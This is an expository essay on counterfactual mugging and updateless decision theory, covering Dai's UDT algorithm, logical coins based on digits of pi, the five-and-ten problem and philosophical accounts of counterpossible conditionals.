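After the coin has landed tails, the agent can only lose $100 by paying.

Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic, which removes an easy reason to pay. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways, in different branches of reality. An agent who pays on tails could say that another version of itself really gets the $10,000. Drescher agrees that paying is easier to justify with a quantum coin, because the 50% describes something physical. With Nesov's coin, hardly any branch contains a version of the agent who collects the money.

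TDT recommends refusing to pay. The coin flip determines what Omega tells the agent, and what Omega tells the agent is an input to the agent's computation, so the flip is in the logical past of the decision. A TDT agent therefore conditions on tails. It recomputes what Omega would have predicted for each output, but Omega pays nothing on tails, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The hitchhiker's rescue was different because it depended on the agent's output.

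Yudkowsky was not happy with this, and in July 2009 he included the case, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, in a list of problems he couldn't solve. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent that expected many such encounters would change itself into one that pays. But he had no general theory on which the agent pays. When Omega asks for the money, the agent already knows how the coin landed. Yudkowsky wanted it to decide as though it didn't know, but he had no formal rule for which knowledge to set aside.

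CDT and EDT agents refuse too. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry calls TDT's answer "undefined" and cites Yudkowsky's view that the agent should pay if the problem keeps recurring. A causal agent would also pay if paying improved its chances in later rounds. Nesov's version has no later rounds, and a TDT agent that follows the 2009 rule has no reason to pay in it.

Drescher had already reached a similar conclusion in *Good and Real*, using another version of the transparent boxes. The predictor errs 1% of the time, and this chance of error plays the same role as the coin. It fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take just that box whether it is full or empty. Drescher argues that an agent that finds the large box empty should still leave the $1,000 in the other box and get nothing. An agent with this policy averages $990,000. An agent that takes both boxes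 whenever the large one is empty averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

Readers of Nesov's post looked for everyday comparisons. In one, a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. You are away, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Those who answered thought you should pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have two reasons to pay Bob that don't apply to Omega, since he will still be your neighbor tomorrow and you may want him to do such things for you again.

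### Updateless decision theory as an algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a month after Yudkowsky's list, Dai proposed a theory on which the agent pays. He considers a program, S, that has access to its own source code and receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. To choose an output, Y, S works out what would follow if it returned each possible output on X.

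The most immediate consequence is that any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive Y. The choice also affects programs that use a different piece of code that always gives the same result as S. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, which runs S wherever the agent, or an exact simulation of it, makes this decision. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it considers many. The algorithm has three steps:

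1. Start with a fixed list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over their histories, E1, E2, E3 and so on. A history is a full record of what happens when a program runs.
2. On receiving X, estimate for each possible output Y how probable each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on X. Call this distribution P_Y.
3. Return the output with the highest value of Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …), where the sum runs over all combinations of histories.

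If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum of the utilities of the separate histories. The weights serve as the agent's original probabilities. Step 2 requires reasoning under logical uncertainty, which Dai left as an open problem. He assumed the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the estimates.

Dai's agent never changes its weights in light of X, and uses X only to identify which of the calls to S it is answering. An agent that updates in the ordinary way would give probability zero to every world in which S never receives X, and scale up the rest. Dai's agent doesn't need to do this, because a world program that never runs S on X, and doesn't depend on the output in any other way, adds the same amount to the value of every option and so can't affect which one is best.

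Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program that runs once for each result of the toss. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs S and deducts $100 if S pays. On heads, it predicts what S would do on tails and adds $10,000 if the answer is "pay". (Dai has heads and tails the other way round.)

| Output when Omega asks | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
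| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays because paying is worth $4,950 more on average than refusing. It knows that the coin landed tails, but it still gives heads its original weight of one half. Even if Omega isn't especially reliable, paying is better as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

Dai uses an urn example to argue that an agent like this can still learn from experience. The urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. What S returns on the input "red" affects the score only in runs that begin with a red ball, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also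 red. The best output is therefore 4/9, the same as for someone who updated. After two red balls, it is 3/8. The two methods lead to different choices only if the agent's output on one input has effects in worlds where it receives another input, as when Omega makes a prediction.

### What follows from fixed weights

Yudkowsky thought that Dai might have solved one of his open problems, and that people might have to accept the solution because of an argument from reflective consistency. But he found the solution startling. As he described the theory, the agent never changes the weight it gives to any universe, even one it knows to be inconsistent with its observations.

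He illustrated this with a coin toss that determines how many copies of you wake up. On tails, one copy wakes up in a red room. On heads, one copy wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green rooms. You wake up in a red room. If you regard yourself as a random member of whichever group exists, this is overwhelming evidence for tails. A UDT agent would act as though heads and tails were still equally likely, because each result leads to exactly one copy in a red room, so a bet made there counts once whether the coin lands heads or tails.

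Some people have tried to justify paying Omega without giving weight to unreal worlds. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, you can't tell whether you are the real person after tails or the simulated one after heads. Suppose the two are equally likely and the simulated person wants the real one to have more money. Then paying has an expected value of $4,950 even for a causal agent. The argument works only if the simulated person's experience is just like yours, and Omega may predict people another way. It also conflicts with the problem's assumption that you know the coin landed tails.

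Because the weights are fixed, UDT's advice also depends on which other worlds the agent gave weight to at the start. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and let *q* be its original probability of meeting No-mega. A payer can expect $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and a refuser $10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 33%. An agent whom Omega has just asked for $100 knows it hasn't met No-mega, but if it never updates, it can't use this knowledge to reduce No-mega's weight.

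Defenders replied that for any No-mega we can imagine an opposite being that rewards payers, and that the two should roughly cancel out. This is sensible when the predictor is made up for the sake of argument, since there is no more reason to expect it than its opposite. The reply doesn't help an agent that began with a badly mistaken view of which predictors exist. An ordinary Bayesian would correct the mistake after enough evidence, while a UDT agent goes on making sacrifices for worlds it once thought likely.

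### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong, another LessWrong writer, argued in 2019 that paying is harder to justify than people think. You would have committed to paying if you had known about the game in advance, but you didn't know and you made no commitment. In Newcomb's problem, people who act as though they had committed to one box tend to find the million there, whereas people who act as though they had committed to paying after tails just lose $100. Even a program that can rewrite itself could keep the money this time and resolve to pay in every future case. Leong also pointed out that people might feel differently if Omega wanted to cut off a hand instead of taking $100.

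A reader replied that we should judge a decision method at the time we choose which one to adopt. Someone who doesn't yet know how future coins will land expects to do better with a method that requires paying. Leong accepted this for future muggings, but he wanted a reason to pay in one already under way. He asked why an agent had to care about what would have happened to it on heads.

He and another forum user separately came up with a case that partly answers this. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

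| The agent would pay | Gain if the coin lands heads | Gain if the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never | $0 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between you and the person you would have been if the coin had landed the other way. Whatever you would do on tails, you are $100 better off on heads if you refuse, and the same is true with heads and tails reversed. But someone who would always pay ends up $9,900 ahead of someone who would never pay, however the coin lands. So even an agent that cares only about the real world would rather be someone who pays.

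This is a strong argument against ignoring the other outcome, but perhaps not against updating. The agent's situation is almost the same after heads as after tails. If it knows that it will decide the same way in both cases, it can condition on heads and still conclude that paying will bring it the $10,000. A TDT agent would reason like this if it treated the two decisions as one computation, as Yudkowsky did with the differently colored rooms. It would then pay without giving any weight to tails.

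Leong suggested making the two requests different, for example by asking for $200 on tails. The agent could then no longer assume that someone who pays on heads also pays on tails, and consistent payers would still gain $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails. This may not be enough, because the reasons for paying $100 and $200 are much the same. In any case, the example doesn't show that the agent should pay in Nesov's original problem, where someone who pays after tails is $100 worse off in the only world that exists.

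### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a logical coin. Omega says it has calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and because 8 is even, it is asking for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay if the digit were even. For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, odd and even each have a probability of 50%, so an agent that would pay can again expect to gain $4,950 on average.

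Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a mathematical truth couldn't have been different. A deterministic coin couldn't have landed differently either, given how the world was before the toss. In both cases, on his view, we replace one piece of an agent's knowledge with another and ask what the agent would then do. It is a separate and difficult question whether Omega could work out what the agent would do if an even digit were odd.

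The change affects what Dai's algorithm does. His program for the physical coin has two runs, and both keep their weights. A program for the digit has only one run, in which Omega calculates the digit and then either asks for money or gives it away. If the agent can't calculate the digit, it is unsure which of these happens, so it pays. Once its mathematical intuition establishes that the digit is 8, the agent gives all its probability to the history in which Omega asks for $100, and it refuses to pay. So a UDT agent, as Dai first described it, updates on what it calculates, though not on what it observes.

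Using a digit of pi could also let Omega cheat. Omega might have looked for an even digit before offering the bet, in which case it could take $100 from every agent that pays. Nesov stipulated that Omega's choice of game doesn't depend on how the digit turns out. A physical coin toss makes the result independent of Omega's motives, but with a digit the agent needs some other assurance that Omega chose it fairly.

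Omega could provide this by tossing a coin to decide whether to ask for money on an odd digit or an even one. In another example from the forum, Omega rewards you if the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It chose these numbers because people have ten fingers, and it decided to reward you rather than punish you because "e", a letter in "reward", is the fifth letter of the alphabet. One reader said that if he could verify that the ten fingers were the only reason for the numbers, he would treat the event as having a 30% chance, even if the bet were about the tenth digit. He would then keep paying however obvious the digit was. But this makes the problem less strange, because the agent is now giving weight to worlds in which Omega asked a different question, and such worlds are possible.

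### A program that writes its successor

The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) has an argument for paying even when the agent can prove what the digit is. It models making a commitment as writing a new program. Suppose an AI has to write a program, *P*, that will face counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi as its coin. The AI can't calculate the digit, but *P* will have enough computing power to. Any gains and losses go to the AI.

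The AI must decide only whether *P* should pay if Omega asks. If *P* would pay, the AI wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If *P* would refuse, the AI gets nothing either way. Writing *P* therefore amounts to accepting or refusing a bet on the digit. An AI that thinks odd and even equally likely values the bet at $4,950 and accepts it. It would refuse only if it were more than about 99% confident that the digit was even.

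*P* then calculates the digit and finds that it is even. To carry out its author's plan, it has to pay anyway. From *P*'s point of view, Omega is asking for $100 because of a fact as plain as 2 + 2 = 4. But if *P* updated on the calculation and refused, its author would have had good reason to write a different program.

The same applies to an AI that expects to become more powerful, since its later self is in the position of *P*. So if an AI is willing to bet on digits of pi at all, reflective consistency seems to require it to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements, which the post calls a "logical prior". A UDT agent's ordinary prior determines how much it cares about different physical worlds. Its logical prior would determine how much it cares about worlds where the mathematics is different, and it would have to keep caring about them even after proving them impossible.

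The post adapted this problem from a more extreme one of Dai's, in which one machine wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi, found that it is odd, and therefore put the paperclip machine in charge of a universe that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put the staple machine in charge of a universe that could hold either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. The staple machine now asks for control, arguing that both machines would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. The paperclip machine would have exchanged a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips for a 50% chance of 10²⁰. If it hands over control now, it will give up all 10¹⁰ paperclips for the sake of a world that can't exist.

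One reader thought the paperclip machine should honor the agreement, but for a less peculiar reason. If such offers are made in a great many real universes, the roles are reversed in about half of them. A paperclip machine that hands over control can expect staple machines elsewhere to do the same, so there will be more paperclips in universes that exist. The reader acknowledged that this argument works only because paperclips have nothing to do with the digit. It might fail for a machine that wanted pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit is odd.

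As with the self-rewriting program in Newcomb's problem, an AI that uses causal decision theory will write *P* to pay only if Omega makes its prediction after *P* is written. An AI that already treats such predictions as depending on the program will write *P* to pay whether the prediction comes before or after.

The argument is most convincing as advice to an AI's author. One commenter on the post distinguished the question of which AI to write, where a logical prior is very likely the right answer, from Dai's question of which decision theory to follow oneself. An agent that already knows the digit can agree that its author was right to want it to pay and still ask why it should pay. Yudkowsky would appeal to reflective consistency, but a causal decision theorist can reject that test here for the same reasons as in Newcomb's problem.

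### Objections to a logical prior

Some readers thought that a logical prior gives weight to the wrong kind of thing. They held that a mathematical statement is part of our description of the world, and that an agent should care about what the statement describes. A statement such as "the millionth digit of pi is odd" picks out a collection of abstract structures, roughly as a description of a room picks out the rooms that fit it. An agent could have a prior over such structures and might use statements to express it. This fits Dai's original proposal, in which he suggested that the agent's preferences should by default cover every mathematical structure. But no structure has a millionth digit of pi that is both odd and even, so a world with the wrong digit would get no weight, and the agent would have no reason to pay for its sake.

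That removes the impossible worlds but doesn't refute the successor argument. The AI that writes *P* doesn't know which description is empty, but it has to decide whether to accept the bet. If it uses its current probabilities, it will still prefer that *P* pay.

Another reader explained why digits might be different from coins. UDT assumes a fixed collection of possible worlds. When the agent looks in a box and finds it empty, it learns which of these worlds it might be in, because the box is full in some and empty in others, but it learns nothing new about the collection. A working calculator, however, shows the same product in every world that contains the calculator. If the agent reads that product, it learns something about all the worlds at once, and may learn that some worlds it had listed don't exist.

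An agent that has learned only its location can sensibly keep using the policy it chose for the whole collection. If it has learned that the collection isn't what it thought, it may judge the policy differently, because it now has a new estimate of how well the policy would do. UDT has no rule for choosing between the old estimate and the new one, because it assumes that the agent knew all it needed to know about the collection from the start. The reader said that this broke UDT's assumptions, and that the answer in this puzzle seemed to be "don't pay up".

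The two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart, though. Suppose a safe contains a physical object, and you can work out the combination by solving a math problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the solution. Another reader used this example to argue that we can usually turn one kind of uncertainty into the other without changing our intuitions, and so should treat them alike if we can do so consistently. This doesn't undermine the distinction between location and state, which concerns what varies across the collection rather than how the ignorance feels. But the agent that wrote *P* could place the same bet on the safe or on the digit, and from its position it has little reason to honor one bet and not the other.

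Another, simpler reply to the comparison with 2 + 2 = 4 is that whoever writes a program was never uncertain about a fact that was obvious to them. An AI that already knew the digit was even would see that *P* could only lose money by paying, and would write *P* to refuse. The logical prior therefore doesn't require anyone to pay because of a fact that was obvious from the beginning. Writers who favor paying in general have said that refusing seems sensible if the bet is about the first digit of pi.

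This limits the damage, but only relative to what the author knew. A successor with much greater abilities may compute the millionth digit as easily as its author computed 2 + 2. It will then have to distinguish between facts that are equally obvious to it, paying when its author was unsure of the fact and refusing otherwise. Two programs with the same abilities and knowledge could act differently because one author had a faster computer. Some later proposals let the agent update on only part of what it learns.

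Carlsmith has pressed this worry furthest. He discusses a version of the mugging with a digit of pi and stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He doesn't think it is a decisive objection to a theory that following it sometimes means knowingly taking a lower payoff. He is troubled that such theories require us to follow the policy we would have chosen from some earlier state of knowledge, but don't specify which state. We could go back to just before we learned the digit, to childhood, or to some imagined state before birth. Many people now reject things they believed as children, perhaps including a religion, and wouldn't want to be bound by policies that made sense then.

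The state of knowledge from which paying looks attractive need not be one that anyone has been in. In Nesov's problem, you learn about the game and its result together, so you were never in the state of knowing about the game but not the result. Someone has to construct that state by removing some of your knowledge and keeping the rest. Carlsmith asks what probability you should give, if enough knowledge is removed, to being born as a square circle or in a world where 2 + 2 = 5. He imagines an agent that carves statues of square circles in the desert and burns itself alive as an offering to the average of all the logically impossible gods.

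A UDT agent would do this only if its prior gave such gods enough weight, and a sensible prior might give them almost none. But Carlsmith argues that we don't know what a sensible prior over impossibilities is. Ordinarily, an agent can refuse a sacrifice because it knows the sacrifice will do no good. An agent that pays Omega after proving that the digit is even has given up that reason, so only its prior can keep it from making absurd sacrifices.

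## How to reason from a mathematical statement known to be false

To give weight to a world with different mathematics, an agent needs to know what would happen there as well as how much that world matters. In the mugging with a digit of pi, when the digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether the agent would pay if it were even, because that determines whether Omega owes the agent $10,000. "If this odd digit were even, the agent would pay" is a counterlogical, a conditional whose if-clause is logically or mathematically false.

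Classical logic implies both that the agent pays and that the agent refuses. Suppose someone has proved that the digit is odd. Then "the digit is odd or the agent pays" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. Now suppose that the digit is even. The first part is then false, so the second must be true, and the agent pays. With "refuses" in place of "pays", the same steps show that the agent refuses. Logicians call the principle that a contradiction implies every statement the principle of explosion.

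The difficulty with bets on pi also arises when an agent considers its own actions. What a program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent that can prove what it will do must reason from a statement it knows to be false when it considers doing anything else.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It is a program that knows its own code and the rules of the game. In one version, it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten I get *y* dollars", with *x* greater than *y*. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

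Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". S has a proof, which goes like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent's search will then turn up a proof that favors the five, so the agent takes the five.
2. It gets $5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half of S has a false if-clause. In classical logic, that makes the second half true.
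4. So if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the agent's code and the rules of the game, so the agent's own axioms are enough to establish this.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system of this kind that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five.

The proof is correct. The agent takes the five, so S is true. But the agent wrongly treats the second half of S as a forecast of what it would get by taking the ten.

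A different search order avoids the trap. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some policy leads to it, and it returns the first such policy it finds. Here the agent would start with $10. If it found a proof that taking the five yields $10, it would take the five and get $5, contradicting the proof. So if its axioms are consistent, there is no such proof. It instead finds a proof that taking the ten yields $10, and takes the ten. The general argument, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is that if the agent could prove it would not choose a policy, it could also prove, by explosion, that the policy leads to the best outcome, and so it would choose that policy after all.

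This protects the agent only when it reasons about its own choice. Suppose it evaluates a program that always outputs "Low", where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The agent can easily prove that the program doesn't output "Medium" and then, by explosion, that outputting "Medium" would be worth 3. If its search checks Medium before High, the agent will name Medium as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose High, a question one could equally ask about a rock with "Low" written on it.

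Their method also needs a proof of the exact outcome, so it doesn't cover problems involving chance. The obvious extension is to calculate expected utility given that the agent chooses a particular policy. But if the agent is certain to choose a different policy, this means conditioning on an event of probability zero, which is the same problem EDT has.

### Editing the code

When Nesov introduced the logical coin, he also proposed a way for Omega to work out what the agent would do. Omega takes the agent's code, finds the part that computes the digit, and replaces its result with a constant. It then runs the edited program.

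His example uses the 10,001st decimal digit of pi, which is 5. Because 5 is odd, Omega doesn't ask for money, but it has to decide whether the agent has earned the $10,000. Suppose the agent's program is "if the digit is odd, pay $100". Omega replaces the test "the digit is odd" with "false". The program now reads "if false, pay $100", so it doesn't pay, and Omega keeps the $10,000. Other programs fare as follows:

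| The agent's rule | If asked, with its code unedited | With Omega's edit | Omega gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the digit is odd | Pays | Refuses | Nothing |
| Pay if the digit is even | Refuses | Pays | $10,000 |
| Always pay | Pays | Pays | $10,000 |
| Never pay | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

The edit doesn't cause an explosion, because it produces an ordinary program that differs from the original. One reader asked what Omega would do with an agent whose code included the line "if a contradiction is provable, pay $100". Nesov answered that the edit introduces no contradiction into the code, so it wouldn't trigger this line.

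But the result depends on how the program is written. Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. A program that multiplies the way schools teach looks up 3 × 3, writes down 8, then looks up 1 × 3 and writes 3 in front of the 8, giving 38. A program that multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so it still gives 39. Nesov replied that the question has an answer only once we say which "3 × 3" we mean, because the fact must have a definite place in the system we are editing. This makes the question precise, but it also means that two programs that always give the same answers can differ in what they would answer if 3 × 3 were 8.

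Dai then asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega used a simpler fact, replacing "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "the 10,000th positive integer" or "0". If so, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd, or if 1 were even. The rest of a program need not depend on a remote digit of pi, but almost all of it depends on facts about 0 and 1, so there is no obvious place to make the edit. Nesov agreed that this edit would be hard and not at all intuitive, but he expected the idea to extend to such cases.

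Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were. The answer depends on the details of Omega's code. An agent that knew those details, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself so that Omega reached the profitable answer. Dai argued that no decision algorithm can pass the test of reflective consistency if problems like this count. Yudkowsky's restriction on the test would exclude many of them, since two agents that make the same decisions could get different payoffs just because their code is laid out differently. But the test would then offer less guidance on logical coins, where it had seemed to favor paying.

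Dai also suggested a less strange way to understand the edit. If Omega makes its prediction by running an edited copy, an agent that computes "odd" can't tell whether the digit really is odd or the agent is a copy whose test Omega has set to return "odd". It is uncertain about its own source code, and it should act as though it doesn't know the digit. The agent can then pay without supposing that mathematics could have been different, but it can no longer fully trust its own calculations. Like the earlier argument that the agent may be Omega's simulation, this works only if Omega runs a copy.

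### Telling the agent that the digit is even

Omega could leave the code alone and give the program the false message "the digit is even", which changes nothing in the mathematics. Dai pointed out that the question of how the program would respond does have an objective answer, which anyone can find by running the program on that input.

The method works for an agent that takes Omega's word, but it can fail for one that computes the digit itself. Suppose an agent's rule is to pay whenever the digit really is even and to refuse anyone it catches lying. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent computes it, concludes that Omega is lying, and refuses, so the real agent doesn't get the $10,000 it would have received if it hadn't checked.

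A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* used this to argue that the logical mugging is not well defined. In the version there, the agent has time to verify the digit. Suppose the digit is odd. The question of what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this seems to have no answer, because a correct verification would have shown that the digit is odd. Asking what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned changes the question to one about an agent with faulty reasoning, which may have good reason to act differently.

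The post's author accepted the objection. An agent that has proved the digit even has to consider a world where the digit is odd, and in that world Omega has to consider a world where the digit is even. Each world is impossible from the standpoint of the other, so stating the problem seemed about as hard as solving it.

Dai thought that his own version, with the paperclip and staple machines, escaped the objection. The problem description specifies only which machine has control and what each can make. It doesn't depend on how the staple machine would have treated the paperclip machine, which a solution has to work out. The post expresses doubt that this helps much, because to judge whether the staple machine's offer is fair, the paperclip machine still has to work out how the staple machine would have judged it in the impossible world.

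Under this objection, the agent still knows that paying will cost $100 if Omega asks for it, but the reward it would have earned on an odd digit is undefined. The $4,950 calculated value of paying depends on that reward, so it is undefined too. Anyone who wants the agent to pay therefore has to supply a rule for Omega to follow.

### Preferring the shorter proof

A reply in the same discussion pointed out that Omega can examine the agent's program in two parts, one that calculates the digit and one that decides whether to pay. Omega can see what the second part would do with the result "even", although the first part will never produce it. The original poster turned this into a general rule that when "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" are both provable because A is false, one should accept the one with the shorter proof.

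Suppose the agent's code makes it pay if the digit is even, and proving this from the code takes 200 lines. The only way to prove that the agent would refuse if the digit were even is to calculate the millionth digit, find that it is odd, and apply explosion, which might take millions of lines. Under the rule, Omega therefore concludes that the agent would pay.

Comparing proof lengths also gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. The proof that taking the ten yields $10 is short because it follows directly from the rules of the game. The proof of S is longer because it needs Löb's theorem and an analysis of the agent's whole program. An agent that compared lengths would use the shorter proof and take the ten.

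The method fails when the falsehood is too easy to detect. If someone finds a 40-line proof that the digit is odd, the principle of explosion gives proofs of about 40 lines both that the agent would pay and that it would refuse. Both are shorter than the 200-line proof that doesn't rely on the contradiction. Which of the two is shorter may now depend on something as irrelevant as an extra "not" in one of them. An agent with long code would also do worse than an agent with short code that behaves the same way. One reader objected, asking why an agent should lose money because it can't arrange for a short enough proof that it pays.

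Someone suggested that perhaps a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have made a commitment that depended on whether 1 equals 1. This is a reasonable limit on the mugging, but it doesn't help with simple programs. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, it takes one line to prove that a program that always outputs "Low" doesn't output "Medium", so the misleading proofs about Medium are about as short as the non-misleading one.

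Proof length also depends on which theorems count as axioms, since an agent can use those without adding any length. One commenter welcomed this because it would let agents with different knowledge disagree about which dependencies are natural. But Omega and the agent may then disagree about what the agent would do. If Omega has the digit as an axiom, it can reach a contradiction in a line or two, while the agent, who still has to calculate the digit, first finds the proof that doesn't rely on a contradiction.

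### A graph of mathematical facts

The other approach is to treat mathematical facts as Pearl treats causes. Yudkowsky had considered a graph with an arrow from each mathematical fact to the facts it makes true, and a later forum proposal describes how an agent might use one. In such a graph, no fact makes itself true, no two facts make each other true, and if A makes B true and B makes C true, then A makes C true. To suppose that a fact is false, the agent also treats every fact downstream of it as false and leaves all other facts unchanged.

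In classical logic, the statements "2 doesn't divide 17", "17 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" all imply one another, because all three are true. In the graph, an arrow goes from "2 doesn't divide 17" to "17 is prime", but no arrow goes from either to "2 + 2 = 4". If 2 did divide 17, then 17 wouldn't be prime, but 2 + 2 would still be 4.

If A implies C but there is no arrow from A to C, the agent may have to suppose that A is true and C is false, which contradicts the implication. The proposal avoids this contradiction by treating "A implies C" as a further fact, downstream of both A and C, that changes along with them. As a result, the agent sometimes gives up a valid implication to keep C unchanged.

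The rule for reversing facts is too simple as well. The number 30 is composite because 2 divides it, but also because 3 does. Reversing "2 divides 30" shouldn't make 30 prime, since 3 would still divide it. The proposal leaves open how to handle facts that have several grounds, each sufficient on its own.

A digit of pi shows a more basic problem. If the agent sets the 10,001st digit to an even number and leaves everything upstream alone, the formula for pi and the rules of arithmetic still give 5. An agent that checked the digit would find an even number if its calculation is downstream of the digit, but a 5 if its calculation is downstream only of the formula and the rules of arithmetic. The graph must already determine what the agent would find, so the method doesn't remove the commenter's objection about verification.

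TDT needs this graph for an agent's own output, and with it the five-and-ten problem is easy. If the agent sets its output node to "take the ten", the rules of the game give $10, even if the agent has already proved that it will take the five.

As in TDT's other problems, the difficulty is finding the graph. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. To calculate this, the agent needs a graph in which its own output and a source of randomness both have arrows to the opponent's act. Searching the world for exact copies of its code wouldn't give it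 that graph, and the search might miss copies that someone had disguised or rewritten in another programming language.

### Whether all such conditionals are true

Philosophers also debate conditionals whose if-clause could not have been true, which they call counterpossibles. These include conditionals that assume a mathematical falsehood. In the standard account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true if the room contains no unicorns.

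Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles*. His best evidence comes from the proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose that there is one, *p*, and let *p*! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *p*. No prime up to *p* divides *p*! + 1, so if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be prime. But *p*! + 1 is larger than *p*, so if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would also be composite. The proof needs both conditionals, although they have the same if-clause and incompatible conclusions. A theory that rejected one of them because of this conflict would reject a step in a valid proof.

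Many counterpossibles still look false. The standard example is about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared" seems plainly wrong. Williamson thinks people reject it because of a mental shortcut. Once they accept that the children would not have cared, they reject the claim that the children would have. The shortcut is reliable when the if-clause is possible, but when the if-clause implies both conclusions, people accept whichever one they reach first and stop looking for the other.

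This is very close to the shorter-proof rule. If Williamson is right, both conditionals are true, so an Omega that follows the rule learns only which one has the shorter proof.

On Williamson's view, a decision theory can't rank options by the truth of such conditionals. For an agent that will take the five, "if it took the ten, it would get $10" and "if it took the ten, it would get $0" are equally true. Probabilities don't help because, as Williamson notes, if an impossible supposition gave every conclusion a probability of 1, B and not-B would each have probability 1, although their probabilities have to add up to 1. But he distinguishes conditionals that are true from those a person is entitled to use. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on his view, but Andrew Wiles couldn't have used it to shorten his proof of the theorem. A decision theorist who accepts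 Williamson's view could look for a standard for when an agent is entitled to use a conditional, but would have to justify that standard as a guide to choice.

### Impossible worlds

Other philosophers think that some counterpossibles are false, and add impossible worlds to the standard account to allow for this. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, argues that people need to reason about impossibilities whenever they disagree about logic, mathematics or metaphysics. For example, set theorists disagree about whether to accept certain axioms. If the truths of mathematics are necessary and one side is right, the other side's theory could not have been true. Yet each side can work out what would follow if the other were right, and neither concludes that everything would. Nolan doesn't rest his case on proofs by contradiction, because he thinks a good one is good because its steps are obviously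 valid, which requires no impossible worlds.

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) shows how the account can work without changing the logic of the actual world. At possible worlds, "and", "or" and "not" behave classically. At an impossible world, each sentence has whatever truth value the model assigns it, so "A and B" can be true there while A is false. A counterpossible is false if its conclusion fails at one of the relevant impossible worlds.

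They defend this with an example of Nolan's. Someone asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got the sum wrong, and false that I would have got it right. Williamson argues that both conditionals are true. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. Since I gave 0 right answers, I would then also have given 1.

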